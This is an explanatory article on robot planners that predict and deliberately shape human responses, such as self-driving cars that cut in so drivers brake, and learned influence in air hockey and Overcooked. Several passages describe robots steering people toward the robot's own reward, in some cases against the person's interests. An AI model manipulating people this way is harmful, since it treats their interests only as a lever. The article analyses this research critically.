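# Robots that plan on learned models of human response: influence and the risk of manipulation

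## What does it mean for a robot to plan on how people will respond?

Some robots choose their actions by predicting how a nearby person will react to each option and picking the one whose predicted reaction best serves the robot's objective. Research on this method usually involves self-driving cars, though it has also been applied to drones and robot arms. The work is part of human-robot interaction, the field that studies machines operating among people. It began largely as a way to make robots less cautious, because a robot that ignores people's reactions tends to wait for them to make room without giving them a reason to. But the same method also lets a robot influence people's movements to serve its own objective. Drivers do this to each other routinely, and most people don't mind. When a machine does it by calculation, it is less clear where ordinary influence stops and manipulation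 or exploitation begins.

Suppose a self-driving car's lane is about to end, and a person in the next lane is driving almost level with it. The car has room to merge behind that driver, and would have room in front if the driver braked a little.

A conventional planner forecasts the other car's path, then looks for a path of its own that keeps clear of it. Because the forecast is complete before the planner chooses a move, it cannot include the other driver's reaction to that move. A response-based planner makes a separate prediction for each move the autonomous car could make. For example, the driver will probably brake if the car pulls in ahead, and will carry on if it drops behind. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposed this kind of planning for cars. In an example from the poster presenting that work, a car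 that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that anticipates braking merges ahead.

Some invented scores make the difference concrete.

| The car's move | Forecast that ignores the move | Car's score | Forecast that depends on the move | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull in ahead | Driver keeps speed | −100 (collision) | Driver brakes | 5 |
| Drop in behind | Driver keeps speed | 2 | Driver keeps speed | 2 |

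The conventional planner drops behind for 2 points. The response-based planner pulls ahead for 5, but it gets the 3 extra points only if the driver brakes. With these numbers, and a car that cannot abort, pulling ahead is better on average only if the driver fails to brake in fewer than about 3 cases out of 100.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, say that most modular self-driving software still predicts first and then plans. They add that on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from real-world logs, the strongest earlier planners that reasoned about other road users assumed that everyone would hold a constant velocity. They argue that more accurate forecasts would not fix the resulting over-caution, because the planner lacks any link between the forecast and its own plan.

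### The general form

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give a notation that covers most response-based planners. The *state* $s$ describes the scene at one moment, here the position and heading of both cars. The robot's *action* is $a_R$ and the human's is $a_H$, here steering and acceleration. The two actions together determine the next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action given what has happened so far.

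A *reward function* assigns numbers to outcomes, and the robot tries to maximize the total. The car's reward might combine the distance it covers with the gap it keeps from the other car. Researchers can also model people as having reward functions. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) models a driver's reward as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to lane boundaries and to other cars. An algorithm estimates the weights from people's behaviour in a driving simulator.

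The remaining piece is the *human-response model*, $g$. Its inputs are the current state and a sequence of planned robot actions, and its output is a prediction of what the person will do. The planner then solves

$$\mathbf{a}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_R} \; R_R\big(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, g(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R)\big)$$

where $s^0$ is the state now, bold letters stand for whole sequences of actions, and $R_R$ is the robot's total reward. To score one candidate plan, the planner feeds it to $g$, plays the plan and the predicted reply forward together, and adds up the robot's reward along the way. The plan with the highest total wins. Typically the robot carries out only the first action of that plan, observes what the person really did, and plans again.

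The conventional planner uses the same formula, except that its forecast, $g(s^0)$, does not depend on the robot's actions $\mathbf{a}_R$. This is the only difference between the two cars in the merge.

The formula leaves the form of $g$ open. Sagheb and colleagues find two common choices in the literature. One assumes the person maximises their own reward function. The other assumes the person has a *latent strategy*, a hidden variable such as "aggressive" or "defensive" that shapes how they act and changes with the robot's behaviour. In recent driving planners, $g$ is often a neural network trained on recorded traffic. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network to generate the other vehicles' movements step by step, given each path the planner's car might take. Distelzweig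 and colleagues use a network of the same design.

A robot cannot influence someone who has no stake in what it does. Sagheb and colleagues restrict influence to settings where each side's reward depends on what the other does and where the person is willing to change course in response to the robot. Under this definition, a robot cannot influence a driver who would rather crash than yield, and can only plan around that driver as it would an obstacle.

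### Commanding one car and moving two

In the formula, the robot chooses $\mathbf{a}_R$ directly and affects $\mathbf{a}_H$ only through $g$. Control engineers call a system *underactuated* when its controller can command only part of its motion directly. Tedrake (2009), in course notes for MIT, illustrates this with the Acrobot, a two-link robot modelled on a gymnast hanging from a bar, with a motor at the waist and none at the hands. To swing itself upright, the robot has to use the way motion at the waist moves the rest of its body. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe driving among humans in the same terms. The robot controls its own car directly and can influence a human-driven car only through the way the driver responds.

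Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, also discusses planners that treat the person as extra joints of the robot. If both parties want the same thing and both know it, the robot can compute one optimal plan for the pair and carry out its own half. People never follow their half exactly, but replanning can help. In an online study, 234 participants solved route-planning puzzles alongside a simulated robot. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept to its original plan. The assumption of a shared goal fails on the road, because the other driver has a different destination and wants to go first.

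The gymnast comparison is limited because the Acrobot's coupling is mechanical and doesn't change, while the coupling in the merge is $g$, an estimate of how a person will respond. That person may be looking at a phone, or may have met this sort of car before and decided not to give way again.

A planner that conditions its predictions on its own moves also treats the interaction as what game theorists call a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game. The robot, as leader, commits to a plan, and the person takes that plan as given and chooses the best reply to it.

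Dragan gives several reasons not to model the robot and the person as equals, each reasoning about the other. Solving the full game is computationally intractable. When the two reward functions differ, the game has many equilibria (combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone), and the robot could not tell which one the person had in mind. People also do not seem to make everyday decisions by solving games. The leader-follower version avoids these problems, but it assumes that the person knows what the robot is about to do and does not try to influence the robot in return.

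Mustafa and colleagues warn that planners of this type may drive too aggressively, since they implicitly expect everyone else to adapt to avoid a collision. They propose sampling several possible reactions to each candidate path, so the risk that a driver will not give way counts against the plan. The objection seems right regardless of the remedy, because the model's structure does not let a follower refuse to follow, only respond in a way that is worse for the leader.

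### A definition of influence

Sagheb and colleagues define influence by comparison with a baseline. Suppose the robot starts with some policy and the person has a usual policy of their own. A new robot policy is *influential* if it meets two conditions:

1. its expected total reward is higher than that of the robot's initial policy, and
2. the person, when interacting with it, follows a policy different from their usual one.

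In the merge example, the robot car's baseline policy earns 2 points by dropping behind the human driver, who keeps the same speed. The new policy earns 5 points by pulling ahead, which influences the driver to brake.

Taken literally, the second condition is stricter than the way Sagheb and colleagues use the word "influence". A policy is a rule for reacting, so a driver who always brakes when someone cuts in has the same policy before and after the merge, even though the driver's action changes. Yet their opening example of influence is a car that nudges into a lane and causes drivers to yield. Their informal wording, in which the robot shifts the person's behaviour in a way that helps the robot, fits their examples better. It also makes the robot's gain a result of the person's changed behaviour, which the two formal conditions do not require. So influence, in the broad sense, is a robot's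 choice of actions that change what a person does and thereby raise the robot's own reward.

This does not take the person's interests into account. If the driver also has scores, say 5 for keeping speed and 3 for braking behind the merging car, then braking loses them 2 points. The verdict would be the same if they had gained 2 or lost 50. The car uses the driver's scores only to predict the braking.

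Real experiments fall at both ends of this range. In one that Dragan describes, a robot hands a person an object such as a mug, which the person must then put on a shelf. People tend to take the mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, and sometimes end up with a twisted arm at the shelf. The robot is rewarded for the person's comfort, so it holds the mug in a way that makes the comfortable grasp also a good one for the shelf. In a driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, participants earned points for making progress, while the robot car was rewarded for slowing them down. Its reward at each moment was the negative of the person's speed, minus 10 for a collision. The same definition counts both robots as influential if they succeed.

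The label's neutrality is useful for engineering because one formula can cover both helpful and hostile robots, but it also means the label doesn't settle any ethical question. Sagheb and colleagues describe influential robots as "manipulating the human's behavior" without meaning it as an accusation. Narrower definitions of manipulation depend on factors such as whether the influence is hidden or bypasses the person's judgement.

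### What a person will do, believes and wants

Dragan writes that robots need to predict what people "will think, want, and do". Each of these requires a different model, and they are easy to confuse.

The response model $g$ predicts what a person will do. It can predict braking quite accurately without containing any information about why people brake.

A model of a person's beliefs includes their guesses about the robot. The leader-follower game assumes that the driver already knows the car's plan, but a real driver has to guess it from signs such as a wheel drifting over the line. Dragan describes a robot arm that, when reaching for one of two bottles, swings further to one side than is efficient so that an onlooker can tell sooner which bottle is its goal. Participants did infer the goal faster. The robot calculates which motion would make the onlooker most confident of its true goal.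 Given a false goal, the same calculation would produce the most misleading motion, so the motion is honest only because the designer chose to convey the true goal.

A model of what a person *wants* is an estimate of their reward function. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward function that best explains the person's behaviour. But behaviour is often ambiguous. Someone mixing batter, for example, may be making pancakes or muffins. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have a robot predict what people with different goals would do, steer the interaction towards moments where those actions would differ, and infer the person's goal from what they do. The robot uses what it learns to help with the meal in a cooking task, and to catch the person sooner in a game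 of hide-and-seek.

Predicting people and inferring their aims can share a single piece of mathematics. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, note that robots need models of human behaviour for both jobs, and that the typical model supposes that people approximately maximise a reward function:

$$P(\mathbf{a}_H) \propto \exp\big(R_H(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H)\big)$$

The better a course of action is for the person, the more likely they are to take it. The formula predicts behaviour when $R_H$ is known, and when it isn't, we can use the formula with Bayes' rule to treat observed behaviour as evidence about what the person wants.

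Even for the same person, the model a robot uses to predict behavior can differ from the one it uses to set its goal. In the mug experiment, the robot predicted the person's behavior by assuming they cared only about comfort at the moment of the handover, but its goal also included their comfort at the shelf. If it had used the short-sighted model for both, it would have handed over the mug in the most immediately pleasant way and left the person to twist their arm.

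A robot with an estimate of $R_H$ can use it inside $g$ to predict the person's response while still maximising its own reward, $R_R$. Or it can maximise $R_H$ itself, which Dragan recommends for robots whose purpose is to help someone, and which *assistance games* formalise by making the person's unknown reward the robot's own. In the merge example, the car predicts that the driver will brake if it pulls ahead and keep speed if it drops behind. If the car keeps those predictions but maximises the driver's score rather than its own, it drops behind instead of pulling ahead, because 5 is better for the driver than 3. Dragan describes a self-driving car as having the same objective as its passenger but a different one from other drivers, so the same car can serve its passenger while influencing the driver in the next lane.

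## How does a robot compute a move that makes a driver yield?

The planning formula accepts any human-response model $g$. In their 2016 paper, Sadigh and colleagues made $g$ an optimisation problem. For each plan it considers, the robot works out what the driver would do if they already knew that plan and wanted the best outcome for themselves. Sadigh's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the method in detail. A 2025 survey of game theory in self-driving, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, still presents the problem this way, with one maximisation nested inside another.

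### The cars and the driver's reward

The planner first has to know where a given pair of actions will take the two cars. Sadigh's simulator treats each car as a point with a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\psi$ and a speed $v$. The controls are steering $u_1$ and acceleration $u_2$, and the car moves according to

$$\dot x = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = v\,u_1, \qquad \dot v = u_2 - \mu v$$

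where a dot means a rate of change and $\mu$ is friction. Applying these rules to both cars over one short time step gives the *joint dynamics*, $s^{t+1} = f(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t)$. The function $f$ has no randomness in it, and the robot sees the positions and speeds of both cars perfectly. Sadigh considers this reasonable for short interactions. It leaves the driver's action $a_H$ as the only thing the robot has to guess.

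The robot models the driver's reward as a weighted sum, $r_H = w \cdot \phi(s, a_R, a_H)$, of five features $\phi$ that Sadigh wrote by hand. Four of them concern only the driver's car and the road: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, how far the speed is from the limit, and whether the car points along the road. The fifth measures closeness to the robot's car. It is highest at the robot's car and falls off smoothly with distance, more slowly along the car's heading than to the sides, so the same distance counts as closer directly behind the car than beside it.

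The robot influences the driver only through this fifth feature. If its weight were zero, the driver's best response would be the same whatever the robot did. When the robot pulls in ahead, it moves the hill into the driver's path. The driver can then keep speed and incur a penalty for being close, or brake and incur a penalty for being slow, and the weights $w$ determine which penalty is smaller.

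The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm uses the earlier formula for how likely a person is to take each course of action, and searches for the $w$ that makes the recorded driving most probable. The probabilities of all possible sequences must add up to one, so weights make the recorded driving probable only if they favour it over the alternatives. Nobody drives optimally from start to finish, so Sadigh used a variant that only requires each demonstration to be better than small variations on it.

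The recordings came from one person driving in the simulator, and Sadigh acknowledges that the method relies heavily on treating all drivers as if they shared one set of weights. The other cars were autonomous and followed precomputed routes, so they never reacted to the driver. The data therefore describe how someone drives among unresponsive cars, which is close to the position the planner later puts every driver in.

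### The driver's best reply

With both rewards fixed, the robot's best move depends on the driver's, and the driver's best move depends on the robot's. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) point out that this leads to an infinite regress, which they avoid with a leader-follower game.

Sadigh arrives at the same game in two steps. She first supposes that the driver watches what the robot has done so far, extrapolates it into a guess at what the robot will do next, and chooses the best response to that guess. Then she replaces the guess with the robot's actual plan. The driver's *best reply* becomes

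$$\mathbf{a}_H^*(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_H} R_H(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H)$$

and the robot solves the earlier planning formula with $\mathbf{a}_H^*$ in place of $g$, so it maximises $R_R\big(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H^*(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R)\big)$. (The papers write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the actions.)

The first step is a plausible account of how people drive. The second assumes much more. The driver must know the steering and acceleration the robot will apply at every moment up to the planning horizon, treat all of it as settled, and find the best possible response. Sadigh's defence is that the horizon is short. If a car is drifting towards the lane line, anyone can see roughly where it will be in half a second, but the driver can't know whether in three seconds it will have completed the merge or pulled back. The robot may also change the plan that the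 driver is assumed to know, because it carries out only the first action and then computes a new plan.

Sadigh concedes that this model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios". Her hypothesis is that it is good enough for everyday driving.

The learning step treats the driver's actions as noisy, but the planner considers only the most likely sequence of actions. It therefore doesn't penalize a plan that works well if the driver responds that way but very badly if the driver responds slightly more slowly. Sadigh names planning with the full range of probable reactions as a next step.

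### A merge with numbers

A small invented example shows what the nested problem does. Suppose a self-driving car is merging in front of a human driver. It chooses how far to intrude into the driver's lane, $m$, from 0 (it stays out) to 1 (it moves fully in). The driver chooses how hard to brake, $b$. Fully restoring a comfortable gap would take $4m$ units of braking, so $4m - b$ is the crowding that remains after the driver has braked. The two rewards are

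$$R_H = -\frac{b^2}{2} - \frac{k}{2}(4m - b)^2, \qquad R_R = 6m - \frac{(4m - b)^2}{2}$$

The driver dislikes braking and being crowded, and $k$ measures their caution, or how much crowding bothers them relative to braking. The robot gains up to 6 points for getting into the lane and loses some for crowding the driver, but loses none for making the driver brake.

For a given $m$, braking slightly more adds $b$ per unit to the driver's penalty for braking and takes $k(4m - b)$ per unit off the penalty for crowding. The driver's best reply is the braking at which the two are equal, $b^* = 4km/(1+k)$. For a driver with $k = 3$, this is $b^* = 3m$, which removes three quarters of the crowding.

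One robot treats the driver as a moving obstacle that will not brake, so it sets $b = 0$. Its reward is then $6m - 8m^2$, which peaks at $m = 0.375$. Another robot substitutes $b = 3m$, which makes its reward $6m - m^2/2$. This rises until $m = 1$, so the robot takes the whole lane.

| | Robot that assumes $b = 0$ | Robot that includes the reply $b = 3m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion $m$ | 0.375 | 1 |
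| Reward the robot predicts | 1.125 | 5.5 |
| Driver's actual braking | 1.125 | 3 |
| Reward the robot gets | 2.18 | 5.5 |
| Cost to the driver | 0.84 | 6 |

Both robots have the same reward function, including the same penalty for crowding. They behave differently because the second robot predicts that the driver will reduce the crowding to a quarter of what the first robot predicts. Since the penalty grows with the square of the crowding, the second robot's predicted penalty is a sixteenth of the first's.

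Braking accounts for 4.5 of the driver's 6 points of cost, and the crowding that remains accounts for the other 1.5. The second robot does about 3.3 points better than the obstacle-avoiding robot, while the driver does about 5.2 points worse than with the obstacle-avoiding robot.

### Sending the gradient through the reply

In the example, the robot chooses one number and a simple formula gives the driver's reply. With two controls per car, a real plan of $N$ steps contains $2N$ numbers, and there is no formula for the reply because each value of $\mathbf{a}_H^*$ is itself the result of an optimisation. Trying every plan would take far too long.

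Sadigh therefore improves a candidate plan by following its gradient, which gives the change in the robot's reward for a small change in each number in the plan. Such a change affects the reward in two ways: directly, and by altering what the driver does. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d R_R}{d \mathbf{a}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R}$$

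Two of the three derivatives on the right are easy to compute because the designer wrote $R_R$ and can differentiate it. The third, $\partial \mathbf{a}_H^*/\partial \mathbf{a}_R$, is harder. It is a $2N \times 2N$ matrix, and each entry gives how much one of the driver's future controls would shift if one of the robot's changed slightly. One could estimate it by slightly changing each number in the robot's plan and solving the driver's problem again each time, but this is slow.

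*Implicit differentiation* avoids this. At the best reply, no small change in the driver's actions can improve the driver's reward, so

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H}\big(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H^*(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R)\big) = 0$$

If the robot changes its plan slightly, the driver moves to a new best reply, where the same condition holds. The expression stays at zero as $\mathbf{a}_R$ varies, so its derivative with respect to $\mathbf{a}_R$ is zero too:

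$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H^2}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H\, \partial \mathbf{a}_R} = 0$$

Solving for the unknown piece gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H\, \partial \mathbf{a}_R}$$

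The matrix in brackets measures how quickly the driver's reward falls when they depart from their best reply. The other factor measures how much the robot's move changes what the driver gains from an adjustment such as braking harder. The driver therefore shifts a lot when the robot's move changes that gain substantially and their reward falls slowly as they adjust.

In the merge example the derivatives are scalars. The second derivative of $R_H$ in $b$ is $-(1+k) = -4$ and the mixed derivative is $4k = 12$, so the formula gives $12/4 = 3$, which matches the reply $b^* = 3m$. At $m = 0.375$, where the obstacle-avoiding robot stops, the driver actually brakes by 1.125. For a robot that models this response, the direct part of the gradient there is 4.5 and the part from the driver's response is 1.125. Both are positive, so this robot keeps moving in.

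The whole procedure is then a loop:

1. Observe both cars and start from a candidate plan.
2. Solve the driver's problem for that plan, which gives the predicted reply.
3. Compute the gradient of the robot's reward, including the part that runs through the reply.
4. Adjust the plan to raise the reward, and go back to step 2 until it stops improving.
5. Carry out the first action only, then start again from the new positions.

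For step 4, Sadigh uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that needs fewer iterations because it estimates the curvature of the reward from successive gradients. She reports that the robot can plan in close to real time.

The search is fast, but it is local. A robot that starts from a plan to drop in behind may settle on the best way of dropping in behind, even if pulling ahead would have scored higher. The derivation also assumes that the driver's reward is smooth and that nothing limits the driver's choice. If a driver is already braking as hard as the car allows, the formula can predict harder braking than is possible.

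Replanning at every step corrects some errors, because if the driver fails to brake, the next plan starts from where the cars actually are. But in this version the weights $w$ stay fixed, so the robot keeps predicting the same kind of driver. In Sadigh and colleagues' 2018 journal article, the robot updates its estimate of the driver during the encounter and can choose moves that test how the driver reacts.

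### Behaviour that nobody programmed

Sadigh tested the planner in three situations, first with a simulated driver, and compared two reward functions in each. The control rewarded the robot for driving fast and avoiding collisions, much like the reward she had learned for the human. The experimental function added a term for something she wanted the human to do.

In the first situation, the cars travel in separate lanes, and the added term is the negative of the human's speed squared, which rewards the robot for slowing the human down. The robot merges in front of the human, and the human brakes. In the second, the robot is ahead of the human in the same lane, and the term rewards it for getting the human to move further left or, in another version, further right. The robot straddles two lanes, leaving the human a third to pass in. In the third, the two cars meet at an intersection, and the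 robot's task is to get the human to cross first. The robot reverses slightly, and the human crosses.

Sadigh and colleagues stress that cutting in, blocking and backing up come out of the optimisation, without hand-coded signals or any explicit model of communication. A human driver would probably read the car's reversing as a gesture meaning "after you", but the planner has no representation of gestures. The driver's modelled reward contains only the five features, so reversing can work in the model only by making more room.

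But the word "uncoded" applies only to the manoeuvres, not the aims. In these three comparisons, the designer told the robot to slow the human down, move them over, or send them first, and the optimiser found manoeuvres that did so. A robot can also influence people as a side effect of pursuing its own goal. In the same work, the robot merges ahead of a driver just to reach its goal faster. Lazar and colleagues note that maximising the autonomous car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the other driver's actions, even though that reward need not mention the driver.

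### Ten drivers in a simulator

The simulated driver responded exactly as the planner predicted, which made the test easy. Sadigh then recruited ten people, eight men and two women, all with at least two years' driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in the same simulator, which shows the road from above. The three situations and the two kinds of reward stayed the same. She hypothesised that people would show more of the desired behaviour when the robot was optimising for it.

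| Situation | Measure | Result with the added term | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent lanes | Human's speed squared | Lower | $F(1,160) = 228.54$, $p < 0.0001$ |
| Robot ahead in the same lane | Human's sideways position | Further left or right, as intended | $F(2,227) = 55.58$, $p < 0.0001$ |
| Intersection | Who crosses first | Human first more often | $\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$, $p < 0.0001$ |

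In the lane-changing case, both the leftward and the rightward versions differed significantly from the control in a follow-up test. In the first situation, people in the control condition kept speeding up, while those the robot merged in front of braked. Their behaviour changed in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver's, which Sadigh attributes to real people not acting exactly as the model predicts.

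The small $p$-values are good evidence that these ten drivers responded, but weaker evidence about drivers in general. The tests have well over a hundred degrees of freedom because they include many observations of each driver.

The experimental and control robots differed in what they were rewarded for, so the comparison supports the claim that the planner can bring about a chosen effect on a real person using a model learned from someone else. It does not show whether the nested optimisation was necessary, since a car with a hand-written rule to cut in front of people would presumably slow them down too. In the 2018 article, which bears more directly on this question, Sadigh and colleagues report that a robot that accounts for the driver's response when planning is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

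The simulator may also have made the planner's central assumption easier to satisfy. A driver looking down on both cars can see the robot's position and heading and predict its path more easily than someone checking a wing mirror. Sadigh lists the simple simulator as a limitation, along with the short planning horizon and the restriction to a single human driver. She writes that it isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several human drivers react to one another as well as to the robot.

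### Planning several seconds ahead

The assumption about the driver's knowledge is easier to accept over a short horizon, but overtaking takes several seconds. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), including three of the four researchers who wrote the 2016 paper, split the problem into two layers in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*.

The upper layer solves a simplified game that covers five seconds in half-second steps. At each step, the driver sees the robot's current action and responds without knowing the rest of its plan, and both choose again at the next step. The modeled driver is noisy, so it does not always choose the best action. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, filling in a table of how good each situation is for the robot. In the simpler version, where the driver stays in one lane, the table has about 74,000 entries. The lower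 layer plans the next half second with realistic vehicle physics and adds the table's value for the situation at the end of that half second.

Fisac and colleagues tested this only against simulated drivers. In a hard merge, with the robot starting behind the human in the next lane, the short-range planner alone overtook the human but never merged, while the two-layer planner did both. In an overtaking test, a version whose table allowed the human to change lanes began by driving up close behind the human, because the game predicted that the human would have an incentive to move aside. If the human stayed put, the robot changed lanes and overtook. Fisac and colleagues call the close approach a "tailgating" strategy, and it too came out of the optimisation.

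In their main experiments, they left out the influence term, which is the gradient through the driver's reply. The lower layer predicted the driver's response to the current plan, improved the plan with that response held fixed, and then predicted again. When they included the term in the hard merge, the robot tried to move over before it had passed the human, and the cars collided. In some other situations the term made no difference. Because it also took a lot of computation, they concluded that omitting it was better for these scenarios.

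They say this happens because the method treats the human as a pure follower who will make way in advance. That may be only part of the explanation, because the simulated driver did correctly foresee the robot's next half second, which is as far as the lower layer plans. But another of their tests supports their explanation. They gave the short-range planner a two-second horizon and placed it behind a driver who held a slow, constant speed. At every step, the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible to get out of the way. The robot braked abruptly and stayed behind. A wrong assumption about what the driver knows can apparently make a robot too cautious as well as too aggressive.

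The merge example shows why a robot that leaves out the gradient can still influence people. Suppose the robot alternates in the same way, holding the driver's braking fixed while it picks its best $m$, then updating the braking to $3m$. Starting from no braking, it picks $m = 0.375$, then about 0.66, 0.87, and finally 1. It never calculates how its move changes the driver's response, yet it ends up taking the whole lane because each round of predicted braking makes a larger intrusion look acceptable.

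## How do robots learn from data what changes a person's behaviour?

Sadigh's planner can predict only those reactions that follow from its hand-designed driver reward. That reward can represent a driver's dislike of being crowded, but not growing distrust of the car or systematic mistakes. Other researchers replaced the hand-designed reward with neural networks that learn from interaction data which moves change a person's behaviour. How far a planner can rely on such a network depends heavily on who chose the moves in the data.

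### Inferring a strategy from the last encounter

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows traffic ahead of roadworks and meets the same commuter every day. The first time the car brakes, the commuter brakes too. If the car had no visible reason to brake, the commuter drives around it the next day. A planner that scores only the immediate reaction would count the first day as a success.

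The method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), summarises the commuter's behaviour during one encounter as a latent strategy $z$, such as following the car or passing it. The strategy stays the same throughout an encounter and can change before the next one, depending on what happened. A neural network, the *encoder*, takes the record of the robot's states, actions and rewards in the previous encounter, $\tau^{i-1}$, and estimates the current strategy as eight numbers, $z^i$. A second network, the *decoder*, uses $z^i$, the current state and the robot's action to predict the next state and reward. Training needs no labelled strategies. It adjusts both networks to predict each encounter as well as possible from the one before, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever about the other party helps with that prediction.

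The robot's policy chooses actions from the current state and $z^i$. The robot learns this policy by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the inner sum adds up the reward over the $H$ steps of encounter $i$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later encounters count for less. The outer sum gives the robot a reason to influence people. What it does today becomes part of $\tau^i$, which affects the other party's next strategy, so an action that costs something today can pay off if it leads to a strategy that suits the robot better. In the commuter example, the car would build up trust first and use it near the roadworks. The reward contains no term for influence.

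Xie and colleagues tested this on two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker earned a bonus for blocks on the left. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that did not model the striker's latent strategy learned to cover one half of the table and blocked 44%. The striker sent 41% of its shots left against LILI, but spread them evenly over left, middle and right against a version of LILI that maximised only the current encounter's reward. Since the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, the blocker could not have raised the share of left shots above about half.

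That result involved no people. The team had planned a study with at least ten participants, but the policy had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against a precise robot and failed when people shot imperfectly. One expert played against the version without influence, which blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard algorithm. So the encoder could anticipate a person who followed the same rule as the robot striker, but the experiment gives no evidence that the full method can influence a person.

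Learning how someone's strategy changes takes a lot of data. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, avoid some of this work by rewarding the robot for keeping the other party's strategy still:

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z^i, z^{i-1})$$

Here $d$ measures how much the inferred strategy has changed since the last encounter, and $\beta$ sets how much stability counts relative to the robot's task. In one simulation, a fast robot car and a slow car approach a hazard in the middle of three lanes. If the robot moves left early enough, the slow car keeps right next time. Otherwise the slow car cuts into whichever lane the robot used last. The robot with the stability term learned to pass early on the left, and it was the only robot in the comparison that learned to avoid all collisions.

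Wang and colleagues argue that stabilising the other agent's strategy shouldn't reduce the robot's task reward in the long run, provided some stable strategy is at least as good for the robot as any other. This condition concerns only the robot's reward. The stability term penalises every change of tactics, including changes a person has good reason to make. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments in simulation, against agents that followed fixed rules.

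Sagheb and colleagues treat these latent-strategy methods as special cases of their 2025 framework. They object that the methods allow a person's strategy to change but assume that the rules governing those changes stay the same, an assumption that fails when people learn over many encounters to recognise how the robot is influencing them.

### Influence that nobody demonstrated

LILI learns by trial and error over repeated rounds. This can be unsafe with people, and learning in a simulator would require a convincing simulated person. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a robot entirely on recordings of people interacting with each other. They are interested in people who perform poorly because of bias or missing information. A best-reply model like Sadigh's would misdescribe these people.

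In one example, a robot in a shared kitchen aims to get its partner to plate the soup. No one in the recordings passes a plate to get a partner to do this. In some of them, though, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on the counter. In others, a player notices a plate nearby, abandons another job and plates the soup.

*Offline reinforcement learning* can join these pieces. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by repeatedly applying the rule

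$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the robot would take there. Suppose a delivered soup earns 20 points, and in 6 of the 10 recordings where a plate lies beside a player, that player goes on to deliver a soup. If we ignore discounting and any other reward, having a plate beside the partner is worth 12 points. The rule passes those 12 points back to the action of putting the plate there, even if the player who originally did it was correcting a mistake and earned nothing. The algorithm that Hong and colleagues use, conservative Q-learning, also lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data, because otherwise the robot would favour moves it has wrongly overrated and never seen anyone try.

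They tested this on a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put ingredients in pots, plate the soup and deliver it. The training data consisted of 25 recordings of 1,200 steps each. In 20 of them, both players played for the standard score. In the other five, one player also got a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, and the partner didn't know this. The researchers then recalculated the rewards in the recordings for two new tasks. One doubled the reward for soups that the robot's partner delivered, and the other doubled it for soups made only of tomatoes.

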